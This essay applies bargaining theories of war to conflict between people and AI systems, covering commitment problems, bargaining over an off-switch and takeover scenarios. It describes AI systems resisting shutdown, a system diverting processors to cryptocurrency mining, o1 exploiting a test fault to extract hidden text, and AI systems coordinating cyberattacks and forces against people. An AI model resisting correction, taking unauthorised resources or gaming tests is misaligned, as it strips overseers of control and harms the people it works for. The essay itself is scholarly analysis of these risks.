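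A party may have less now than it expects to get from a war. If A is as strong as B but holds only 0.3 of the good, it would rather fight, because it expects 0.4 from a war. B can prevent this by handing over another 0.1, which leaves B with 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it would expect from a war. Powell points out that B saves exactly *d* by giving way, however much it has to concede. The two can never both prefer fighting to the present division, because together they expect only 0.8 from a fight and already have 1.

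The good in this model has a fixed size, so anything A gains in a deal, B loses, but both want to avoid the damage of a war. That common interest weakens if the good is positional. A party that cares only about having more influence than its rival loses nothing it values when a war ruins both equally. For two such parties, *d* is zero, and the only deal both would accept gives A exactly *p*. If both are even slightly too optimistic about their chances of winning, there is no deal that both would accept.

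Wanting the same good therefore doesn't explain why two parties fight, and neither does the lack of a common power, at least by itself. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it, but Fearon objects that this doesn't explain why states would choose something so destructive when they could make a deal. The same objection applies to Hobbes's argument that scarcity makes people enemies, unless people enjoy conquest for its own sake, as he thought some do.

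### When both sides expect to win

The calculation so far assumes that A and B agree about *p*. Suppose instead that each puts its own chance of winning at 0.7. With *d* = 0.2, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a fight and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 1.12, so no division satisfies both. If each puts its chance at 0.6, both estimates still can't be right, but each side demands only 0.48 and a deal is possible. Bargaining fails when the two estimates add up to more than 1/(1 − *d*), which here is 1.25.

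Fearon asks how this could happen to rational parties. If they had the same information, they should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. They could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but they may have good reasons not to.

Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it.

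Two sides can also agree about who would win and still fight, because neither knows how bad fighting would be for the other. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war over a good worth 1 to each. A would lose 0.1 by fighting, and A thinks B is equally likely to lose 0.1 or 0.4. If A takes 0.6 of the good, B will accept that in either case. If A takes 0.9, B will accept only if it would lose 0.4 by fighting. Otherwise there will be a war, which is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A on average. Taking 0.9 is therefore worth (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 to A on average, which is more than the 0.6 it could have safely, so A accepts a 50% chance of war.

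B could warn A that it will fight, but B would gain from giving this warning whether or not it was willing to fight, so A learns nothing from it. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary discounted Russian warnings in advance, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Mobilising troops can make a country's threats more believable, because a country that did not intend to fight would hesitate to mobilise, but it also makes war more likely.

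Hidden strength is a harder problem than hidden costs of fighting, according to *Causes of War* by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024). If both sides know who is stronger and only their costs are secret, a mediator can propose giving each side a share of the good equal to its chance of winning. Both will accept, because fighting would give them the same share on average, but of a damaged good. If strength itself is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will accept only a large share, and a weak side would claim to be strong to get the same share unless the claim carried some risk of war.

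Powell doubts that secrets explain enough wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, and fighters usually know a great deal about each other well before ten years have passed. Better information would not have brought Britain and Germany to a deal in 1939. As Britain became more confident about what Hitler wanted, it found that it was unwilling to satisfy him, so it went to war.

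### When one side is growing stronger

Powell argues instead that a deal can fail because one side could not be trusted to keep it. Suppose people and an AI system have to divide one good now and another later, each worth 1. People would win a fight now with probability 0.9. If they wait, the system will improve and their chance of winning will fall to 0.1. Whoever wins a fight now keeps both goods, but the fight destroys a fifth of each.

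| What people do now | From the good now | From the good later | Total for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1.44 |
| **Keep the peace, at best** | 1 | 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 | 1.28 |

Even if the system lets people have all of the first good, it can later expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a fight over the second. It will not accept less than that, so people can keep at most 0.28 of the second good. They therefore do better by attacking now.

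Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 0.75 of each good. People would then have 1.5 in total instead of the 1.44 they could expect from an immediate fight, and the system would have 0.5 instead of 0.16. But when the second good arrived, the system would have every reason to demand more than 0.25 of it. People can foresee this, so they have no reason to accept the deal. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

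Unlike Hobbes's farmer, people in this example needn't expect an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining power may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. This can happen even if both sides know each other's motives perfectly and neither is especially greedy.

In this example, people attack because their information is accurate. If they wrongly believed that their later chance of winning would be 0.4, they would expect the system to demand only 0.48 of the second good. Peace could then be worth as much as 1.52 to them, so they would have no reason to attack.

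The size and speed of the change also matter. With the other numbers unchanged, people have a reason to attack only if their later chance falls below 0.3. Powell gives a condition for a long series of goods, when both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. If one side's chance of winning rises by Δ in a single period, bargaining breaks down when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

With *d* = 0.2, the rise has to be more than 25 percentage points. An AI system whose chance rose from 0.1 to 0.9 in one period would far exceed this threshold. If the same rise took eight periods, at ten points each, no period would meet the condition.

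The First World War is one of Fearon's examples. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, though it probably made Germany readier to risk one. He adds that a rising power may have a reason to give up some of its new strength. For example, European states that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours gain some too.

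A deal can also fail when there is an advantage in striking first, as Hobbes's case for anticipation requires. Suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and fighting again destroys a fifth of the good. Each side can expect 0.56 from attacking first and won't settle for less, so their demands again add up to 1.12. Unlike the overconfident rivals, who made the same demands, these two have judged their chances correctly. They would still prefer an enforceable peace. Fearon compares them to gunslingers who would both rather live than duel but, without a sheriff, each fear being shot in the back.

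Fearon thinks that advantages this large are rare, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. A smaller advantage is still dangerous because it narrows the range of safe deals, which makes a misjudgement more likely to cause a war.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game in which people either trust an AI system or try to shut it down, while the system either cooperates or fights. As in Moehler's assurance game, peace and mutual attack can both be stable, and which one occurs depends partly on what each side expects of the other. If the system's incentive to seize control is strong enough, only mutual attack is stable. The system would have more reason to fight if it expected people to attack soon. Fearon thinks a few rivals should be able to reach peace by talking when each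 would attack only out of fear of the other, but this assumes they can believe each other.

### Goods that are hard to divide

Fearon thinks that the goods Hobbes singled out in the *Elements*, which people can neither share nor divide, are rarer than they look. Rivals can reach a deal over a good that seems indivisible if one side pays the other for its claim, as the United States paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Hobbes himself later recommended drawing lots for such goods in *Leviathan*.

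When rivals can't divide a good, they can draw lots for it instead of fighting. Suppose the good is worth 1 to each of them, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the good's value. The fight is then worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both gain because the lottery gives them the same chances of winning as the fight but destroys none of the good's value.

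If B loses the draw, it has nothing, and a fight would still be worth 0.32 to it. Powell therefore argues that an indivisible good is not a separate cause of war. The two sides can find a deal, but they need something to make the loser accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

In practice, people refuse many of these solutions. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Fearon observes that nobody seems to have suggested that the two candidates take turns as king, which would have broken too many conventions. Baliga and Sjöström mention sacred places over which neither side will accept less than complete victory, and add that pride or ideology can rule out tossing a coin. An AI system might not share these objections, but that would not help if the people it bargained with still held them.

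People and AI systems could easily divide electricity, processors or land, but they would find it harder to share control over a single decision, such as whether to switch a system off.

### Why Goldstein expects AI and people to fight

Goldstein accepts that most conflicts don't end in war, but he argues that the usual reasons for peace may be missing between people and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason about what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as people. Much weaker or stronger systems would need a separate argument.

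He gives several reasons why both sides might misjudge the systems' strength. Developers measure AI capabilities with tests, but nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. There have been no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. A war might be mainly over information and computer networks, and some human weapons, such as germs, would be useless against machines. Developers also can't fully explain how their systems choose what to do, and the systems often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those they were trained for.

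These reasons show that the result would be hard to predict, but not that the two sides would disagree about it. If neither knew anything and both put their chances of winning at one half, they could easily agree to share the good equally. Goldstein recognises this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from people, both sides may bluff, and people may be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool.

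In the model, the last of these can make bargaining fail even when the system is not overconfident. If people are certain that they would win, they demand at least 0.8 of the good when *d* = 0.2. A system that puts its own chance of winning at 0.3 demands 0.24, so the two demands add up to 1.04, which is more than the whole good. Any system that put its chance above 0.25 would prefer a fight to the best offer people would make.

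*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a related argument about rival countries. Countries can count each other's planes and missiles but not their AI capabilities, and one may not know that the other has already broken into its computers. Both could therefore go to war expecting to win. This supports Goldstein's claim about measurement, although it concerns countries that use AI, not AI as a separate party.

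Goldstein also expects power to shift quickly, for three reasons:

- **Scaling.** Language models have improved predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and developers have a financial incentive to continue.
- **Sudden gains.** Models sometimes start to perform tasks that smaller models could not do at all.
- **Self-improvement.** AI systems may help to build better AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

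By Powell's condition, steady scaling should be the least dangerous of these, because each side can adjust the deal as the balance of power changes. Goldstein himself cites later work by Fearon arguing that bargaining may still prevent war when power shifts continuously, and he worries more about sudden jumps. But even a sudden improvement in test scores may change the odds of winning a war only slightly.

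A party can also attack in advance only if it expects the jump. Suppose people in the earlier example don't know whether their chance of winning will fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.9. They could keep up to 0.28 of the second good if it falls and up to 0.92 if it stays. If both outcomes are equally likely, peace is worth up to 1 + (0.28 + 0.92)/2 = 1.6 to them, which is more than the 1.44 they expect from fighting. Attacking would make sense only if they thought the jump was more than 75% likely. Uncertainty about future systems is therefore often a reason to wait, at least for people who act on these calculations rather than out of fear.

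### Bargaining over the off-switch

Some goods shift the balance of power when they change hands. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Baliga and Sjöström call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only to have them come back for more.

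Goldstein argues that an off-switch is a good of this kind. People want to be able to turn an AI system off, and a system with a goal has a reason to resist. If it accepts the switch, it becomes weaker in every later dispute, and people could use their new strength to take back whatever they offered in return. The right to self-improve raises the same problem in reverse, since a system that improves itself can later demand more. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise here, because even a limited right to improve makes the system somewhat more powerful.

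But a limited gain may be compatible with peace. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the goods, then by Powell's condition people would not attack over improvements that each raised the system's chance of winning by less than 25 percentage points. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about territory. Two states have a reason to fight over strategic land only if the smallest piece they can hand over sharply changes the odds of winning. If they can transfer the land in small enough pieces, they can keep adjusting the deal.

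This makes computing power easier to bargain over than an off-switch. More computing power also makes a system stronger, but people can grant it a few processors at a time and watch what happens. A working off-switch gives people a large advantage all at once. The two sides could perhaps agree on a weaker switch that stops only some of the system's servers or pauses it for a day, though the system might worry that people would use the pause to install a stronger one.

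Based on this diagnosis, Goldstein proposes better measurement of capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a ban on recursive self-improvement. Slower growth would help with a power shift even if no one could measure the shift exactly. Better measurement is less certain to help. It could settle a disagreement about strength, but people could also learn from it that they are about to lose their advantage.

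### How much the argument establishes

Goldstein shows that the known causes of war could be present between people and AI, but that doesn't show war is likely. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon partly agrees, conceding that secrets and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of international politics and so can't by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a treaty.

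Another objection is that AI systems are not a single party. Different companies build them for competing customers, and a system that only follows instructions takes its owner's side. Goldstein replies that systems with their own goals could act together without a government. They might vote online, pool money in cryptocurrencies and use cyberattacks to punish systems that refused to cooperate. He imagines them starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers and later raising money for forces to protect themselves. Even poorly coordinated systems might wage a guerrilla war, and one very capable system or a swarm of identical copies could act as a single party without this organisation.

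This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI systems could not fight a war. Division among AI systems makes them weaker in a war, but it also makes a reliable peace harder to negotiate, because somebody has to accept a deal on behalf of the systems and make the others keep it. If half of them ignored an agreement about processors, people would have little reason to honour their side. People are divided too, and a company might make a private deal with a system that left everyone else worse off.

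AI systems might in other ways be better than people at making lasting promises. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes devices that hold a party to its promise, either by penalising it for breaking the promise or by removing the option, as when soldiers burn their boats so that they can't retreat. If the system in the shifting-power example could bind itself to accept 0.25 of the second good, people would lose their reason to attack.

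People would have to be able to check that it had done so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how a country with powerful AI could reassure its rivals, says that current training methods sometimes fail to make systems follow their written principles. It treats verifying claims about AI systems as an open technical problem. A system's promise would have the same weakness until people could verify it.

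Perfectly believable promises could also cause a fight. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who can bind themselves in ways that people cannot. If Alice commits to accepting no less than 50% of a resource and Bob commits to accepting no less than 70%, no split can satisfy both. They may then fight, even though neither has lied and each believes the other.

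## What changes when one side is much stronger

Rivals have a reason to make a deal because each can hurt the other. Hobbes thought this was true of all people because even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a plot or with allies. An AI system might be far weaker than the people who run it, or one day far stronger than all of them. In either case, only one side could do the other much harm.

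The second step of Hobbes's argument fails when one side is much stronger, because the weaker side has little hope of winning. Later in *Leviathan*, when explaining God's right to rule, Hobbes wrote that if any man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes therefore expected extreme inequality to produce rule rather than war.

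### When the AI system is the weaker side

Suppose an AI system wants more processors than its owner has given it. Their interests conflict, but the owner doesn't need to bargain because he can refuse, retrain the system or delete it. Goldstein leaves AI systems much weaker than humanity out of his account of war because they would pose little risk to us even if their goals conflicted with ours.

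A weak system can still take things in secret, as ROME did when it diverted Alibaba's processors to cryptocurrency mining. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple game to show when a system would steal. The system either buys a good or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. They punish it only if that costs them less than letting the theft go. If a stolen hour of computing is worth $100 and it would cost $1,000 to trace and punish the thief, people will let the theft go, so the system has no reason to pay. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

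Taking from weak AI systems may also harm people later. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in their replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, imagine that people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. An AI system's desire for power or self-preservation would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. The successors of a deleted system could expect the same treatment, and one of them might be strong enough to resist.

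### Hume on creatures who cannot resist

In the same part of the *Enquiry* that deals with scarcity, Hume imagines a rational species that lives among us but is so weak in body and mind that it could "never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property that we had to respect. Rules of property are useful when both sides gain by keeping them, and here the stronger side would lose nothing by ignoring them.

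If AI systems are like Hume's weak creatures, a system that wanted land would have no claim to any, and people would owe it kindness at most. Even the kindness is uncertain, because Hume's creatures feel resentment and so can presumably suffer, and nobody has established that AI systems can.

Hume's passage is more troubling if people are the weak creatures. A far stronger AI system that reasoned as Hume does would see no use in respecting human property, and people would keep their houses and fields only with its permission. Hume says that compassion and kindness would be the only check on the stronger side. He was writing about human masters, whom he took to have some compassion, but an AI system might have none.

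One may object that robbing someone who can't resist is more unjust than robbing someone who can, not less. Hume can agree that it is cruel. But he claims that the weak can rely only on other people's dislike of cruelty, and one of his own examples suggests that this may protect them very little. He writes that Europeans in America were tempted to see the people already living there as weak in this way, and threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

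Hume also gives a more encouraging example. Men, when united, are strong enough to deny women all property, and in many nations they did. Yet Hume thought that women could commonly "break the confederacy" through social skill and charm, and so come to share men's rights. The stronger side is seldom united, so a weak AI system might win over some of its users, and people facing stronger AI systems might win over some of those systems.

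Hume's conclusion applies only to creatures incapable of any resistance. It doesn't apply to Hobbes's weakest man, who can still resist through a secret plot. Most unequal rivals are somewhere between these two cases.

### How little the weaker side can bargain for

The earlier bargaining model also covers the cases in between. If people would win a fight with probability *q* and the fight would destroy a fraction *d* of the good, their share can be anything from *q*(1 − *d*) to *q* + *d* − *qd*.

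| System's chance of winning | Share that fighting destroys | Least people accept | Most people can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **0.99** | 20% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| **0.99** | 5% | 0.95% | 5.95% |
| **0.999** | 0.1% | About 0.1% | About 0.2% |

If the system has a 0.99 chance of winning a fight and the fight would destroy 5% of the good, people can get at most 5.95% of the good in a settlement. Nearly five of those percentage points come from the damage, and only one comes from people's chance of winning. A weak party's bargaining power therefore comes mostly from the harm a fight would do. People may also get far less than 5.95%, because a system that can make a single final offer has no reason to offer more than 0.95%, which is what people would get on average by fighting.

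There is still a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, so the model predicts peace. But if people start with the whole good, they have to hand over at least 94% of it to keep the peace.

The prediction also fails if people can't live on what is left. Suppose they need a tenth of the good to survive. A share of 5.95% is worth nothing to them, and they would do better to fight for their 1% chance of winning. Growth can make a deal possible again. If the supply doubles and their needs stay the same, they need only 5% of the new total, which is less than their 5.95% share.

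Goldstein also excludes much stronger systems from his model. He says that strategic models of conflict do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. In the formula, *q* and *d* both approach zero, and so does the weaker side's share.

### Whether conflict would end in destruction

This restriction matters to an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. *AI Survival Stories* had argued that AI workers would promote some people's welfare over that of others and would come into significant conflict with humans. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that nation-states also plan for the long term, favour their own citizens and come into serious conflict with other people, yet this alone gives little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. A convincing argument would have to describe how the destruction would happen, for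 example by pointing to nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them.

Svarc makes a similar objection about power. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. Likewise, an AI system could want some power without wanting it at humanity's expense. Svarc points out that *AI Survival Stories* does not defend the much stronger claim needed to predict humanity's destruction, which is that a system with almost any goal would do best by pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity.

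Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to both points, but reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, since each worries about the damage its rivals could do. Deterrence requires somewhat comparable power, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI system. Cappelen and colleagues add that their argument covers thousands of years, and that states might also cause extinction in that time.

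Svarc is right that conflict does not entail destruction, but states are a poor guide to what happens between very unequal parties. Some very unequal states live in peace. France could overrun Monaco within hours and shows no wish to. But Monaco's safety doesn't depend on its own strength. Other countries would object to an invasion, French voters would be appalled, and France would gain very little. People facing a far stronger AI system would need some protection of this kind, and the exchange doesn't establish whether they would have it. Cappelen and colleagues don't claim to show that they would lack it. They say the argument about power only has to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

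### Whether the stronger side would stop at subsistence

A stronger side might also leave people alive but poor. Vredenburgh, another critic in the same journal, suggests that competition for resources could leave average human wellbeing unacceptably low. She thinks this should count as an existential threat, alongside extinction and a widespread loss of autonomy.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition left out the possibility that people survive in poverty, but they doubt that this is likely. They see little reason for people to stay poor if people and AI systems coexisted peacefully, or if people were in control, unless keeping control used up vast resources. If AI systems were in control, people would be poor only if the systems intended it. If competition for resources gave the systems a reason to reduce people to subsistence, it would seem to give them a reason to let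 people die as well.

This reply works for a system that gains nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them. Other systems could have reasons to stop before taking everything. People who can do a little damage can bargain for a small share. Seizing the last few fields from scattered villages may require more resources than the fields are worth. A system may also benefit from feeding people who produce something it can use.

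Thompson models this last possibility with a system that wants zinc to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong to punish. Suppose it can seize 100 tonnes this year, after which discouraged people will produce only 20 tonnes a year for it to take. Or it can tax them 60 tonnes every year. If it values a tonne next year at δ times a tonne now, it does at least as well by taxing when

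δ(100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60,

or δ ≥ 0.5. Thompson expects a system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to choose the tax. But a system that expected its developers or a rival to replace it within a year could be very impatient, however long it was able to last.

A ruler of this kind would leave people only what kept them productive, which might be very little. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract in the long run. This makes Vredenburgh's outcome more plausible than Cappelen and colleagues allow.

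People might do better by refusing to produce a surplus. Thompson considers an AI system that has only one opportunity to take zinc. If people produce only enough for themselves, there is almost nothing to steal, and the system may prefer to pay them in advance to make more. The idea comes from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system, they have nowhere to flee, and the system cares little about the future. The list needs one more condition, because even a patient system could get rid of people if it could use their land and energy more productively itself. Thompson's answer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a party that is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to others.

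### Allies among the strong

Hobbes's weakest man could join with others against the strongest, and people might find allies among AI systems. In another version of Thompson's model, several equally strong systems each control an area. If one system takes too much, people move some of their production to a rival's area, so a patient system takes less in order to keep them. This works only if people can leave and the rival takes less.

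Cappelen and colleagues discuss the philosopher Leonard Dung's suggestion that AI systems aligned with human values might restrain misaligned ones. Suppose a superintelligent system has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% will be aligned, and if all of them bargain peacefully, people's allies will get about 30% of the resources. Most people would prefer that to a 30% chance of getting everything. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill people anyway, and making the aligned ones safe might have left them less capable.

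In the discussion of Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a war between AI systems could be worse for people than rule by one of them. A system that develops a few days faster can greatly increase its own share of resources, even though the extra speed adds almost nothing to what all the systems can have in the long run. A system at war could therefore have a strong reason to seize what people need. Christiano thought this was the most likely way for humanity to die after AI systems had taken over.

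### Earth's share of the sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) rejects some optimists' argument that superintelligent systems would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He imagines a system that builds a shell around the Sun to capture all its light. Leaving a hole for the Earth would mean giving up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light, the same fraction as $77 is of the $170 billion owned by the businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he would not do so unless he wanted to.

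Yudkowsky argues that people could buy sunlight from a much stronger AI system only if they used it to produce more of what the system valued than the system could produce with the same light, which he says would be surprising. Comparative advantage did not protect horses once there were cars, because feeding them was not always profitable.

Humans might also threaten to fight for the Earth's sunlight. By the formula above, they could insist on it if their chance of winning, or the share of the Sun's output that a fight would destroy, were more than about 4.5 in ten billion. That chance is tiny, but they would still need to have it once the system could enclose the Sun. If they made the deal earlier, they would have to trust the system to honor it after becoming stronger.

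Yudkowsky's argument depends on there being at least one system that wants all the sunlight. He thinks commercial pressure will produce one, because if a system escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into software and retrieve a hidden text. The software had failed to start because of a fault in the test, but o1 found another fault that let it start the software with a command that printed the text.

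This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent at a task, but weak evidence of how much energy the model would seek after finishing. Still, a single system without limits could be enough to cause conflict if the others could not or would not stop it.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Yudkowsky says his argument applies to systems that do not care about people. He, Soares and Christiano disagree about how likely such systems are.

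Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an indifferent system would take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, as long as each source yielded more energy than collecting it used. The system would also have a reason to fear people, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another. This is Hobbes's anticipation again, this time by the much stronger side. Christiano replies that a very powerful system could guard against people using less than a trillionth of its resources.

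He estimates that killing people would increase a system's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that to help aliens or to respect gods they doubt exist. If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference for or against people's survival would outweigh it.

Slight concern for people is enough to leave them a share only if the system cares more about the first units of a good they have than about later ones. In the earlier calculation with logarithms, which has this property, an agent that gives the other side's share a weight *w* leaves that side a fraction *w*/(1 + *w*) of the good. With a weight of one in a billion, a system would leave people about a billionth of the Sun's output, or roughly twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But if the system values every unit of energy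 equally, and counts a unit in human hands as worth a billionth of one in its own, it gains by taking every unit, and people get nothing.

Yudkowsky also argues that if a system did care about people, it could sustain them even in a small solar system, because eight billion human bodies use only about 800 gigawatts. This is true if it cares a good deal. If it cares only enough to leave people a billionth of the available power, the total matters very much, since a billionth of the 20 terawatts that people use today would sustain only 200 bodies. Slight concern would therefore protect people much better after a system had expanded into space than before. A patient system might still spare them from the start, since Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month.

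Soares thinks that making a system care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He considers it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it would replace humans with a version it liked better. The argument continued in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), where Christiano answered that people who want to help weaker creatures usually ask what those creatures want, and would notice if the creatures did not want to die. Another participant asked why a system with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of cruelty, such as a wish to see its enemies suffer. Christiano replied that he disputed only the claim that AI systems would be indifferent. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

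Yudkowsky is right that an indifferent system would have no reason to spare anyone just because the solar system is large. Christiano is right that the gain from killing people could be too small to decide what the system does if it has any feelings about them. A system that copied human desires would probably have some such feelings, because people care a little about creatures that cannot resist them. One participant wrote that he wished chickens well and would spend much of his own money to end factory farming, yet would not mind a future without chickens. Most people wish chickens no harm but eat them anyway, because sparing them would mean giving up something they value.

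## How likeness, trade and law can keep rivals at peace

People seldom rely on kindness alone when strangers want what they have. A baker is safe from her customers partly because they would rather buy bread than steal it, and partly because the police would come if they stole it. Armies at war often spare each other's hospitals because each side has hospitals the other could attack. Similar protections might work between people and AI systems that want the same scarce goods.

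### Limits that both sides can see

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can often coordinate without talking if one solution, called a focal point, stands out to all of them. For example, when several players each write down a positive number and win a prize only if they all write the same one, they tend to choose 1. Each player expects the others to think of it, although any other number would also win if everyone chose it.

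Schelling thought focal points also help to keep wars limited. Both sides can recognise the water's edge as a boundary, but an army that stopped two thirds of the way across an island would give its enemy no idea where it meant to stop next. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not try to conquer each other's territory.

Goldstein applies this idea to a war between people and AI systems. He treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, which is another name for the assurance game. In the story behind the name, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a hare. Each side in the war gets the following share of the disputed resources:

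| | The other side limits the war | The other side fights totally |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits the war** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Fights totally** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other side will show restraint, restraint pays better than total war when

0.4*p* > 0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 1/2. A side that is 60% sure of the other expects 0.24 from restraint and 0.22 from total war. At 40% it expects 0.16 and 0.18, so it fights totally, even though both sides would prefer a limited war. A focal point can raise both estimates above one half without changing what either side wants.

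The amount of trust needed for restraint depends on the payoffs. If a surprise attack were worth 0.38 instead of 0.3, each side would have to be more than five-sixths sure that the other would hold back. If mutual total war left both with nothing instead of 0.1, any chance above zero that the other would hold back would be enough.

### What AI systems would have to lose

Schelling added, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), that it matters whether a limit applies to both sides. If one side breaks the limit, the other should be able to respond in kind. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and not at its civilians. He wanted to give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities, which made sense only because each side had cities the other could attack.

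Goldstein argues that AI systems may have nothing equivalent. Any general-purpose system might be able to fight, so people could not offer to spare AI civilians in return for their own safety. Data centres may be inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people. A ban on germ weapons would protect only people, because germs do not harm machines. People and AI have also never fought a war, so they have no precedents to follow. Even the simple rule of treating others as they treat you requires some act that counts as the same treatment.

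AI systems are more physical than this picture implies. Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons may be no worse than other weapons for systems that exist mainly in the cloud, but the cloud consists of buildings that are full of processors and would burn like any others. Processors need electricity, as people do, so both sides could have a reason to spare power stations, and either could retaliate in kind if the other attacked one. Unlike a person, though, an AI system could have copies in twenty countries and might lose little if one building burned.

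Goldstein proposes creating more such matches by making AI systems more like humans. Developers could keep civilian and military systems clearly separate. They could also give systems physical or even partly biological bodies, so that the same weapons would threaten both sides. People could grant AI systems their own state, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any war could stop at a border. Where no natural match exists, governments could publish what the physicist Leo Szilard in 1955 called price lists. A list might pair each human city with a cluster of computers that the AI systems would lose if they destroyed that city.

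### When likeness helps and when it hurts

This advice seems to conflict with the earlier finding that parties with similar wants compete. A system with a body would need room and energy for it. A system with its own country would hold land that people might want, and seven countries already claim even parts of Antarctica. But people and AI systems can be alike in some ways and not in others, and different kinds of likeness have different effects.

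| What both sides have | Effect on competition | Effect on fighting |
|---|---|---|
| **A self-regarding desire for the same rival good** | More competition if the good is scarce | Gives them something to fight over |
| **Something they fear to lose** | None, unless keeping it takes a scarce good | Allows restraint in return for restraint, but can also add distrust |
| **The same conventions** | None | Makes limits easier to recognise |
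| **The same way of judging evidence** | None | Makes them less likely to disagree about who would win |

Shared conventions are the safest kind of likeness, because two neighbours can agree that a fence marks the boundary without wanting the same things. AI systems may already have many of these conventions. Goldstein worries that engineers will build AI agents with no particular knowledge of the culture that limits human conflict. But language models learn from human writing, including histories of war and the laws of war. A model trained on these could predict that people would see a coastline or a hospital as a limit. Even if it doesn't care about hospitals, in a stag hunt each side's expectation that the other will stop at that limit can be enough to make both stop.

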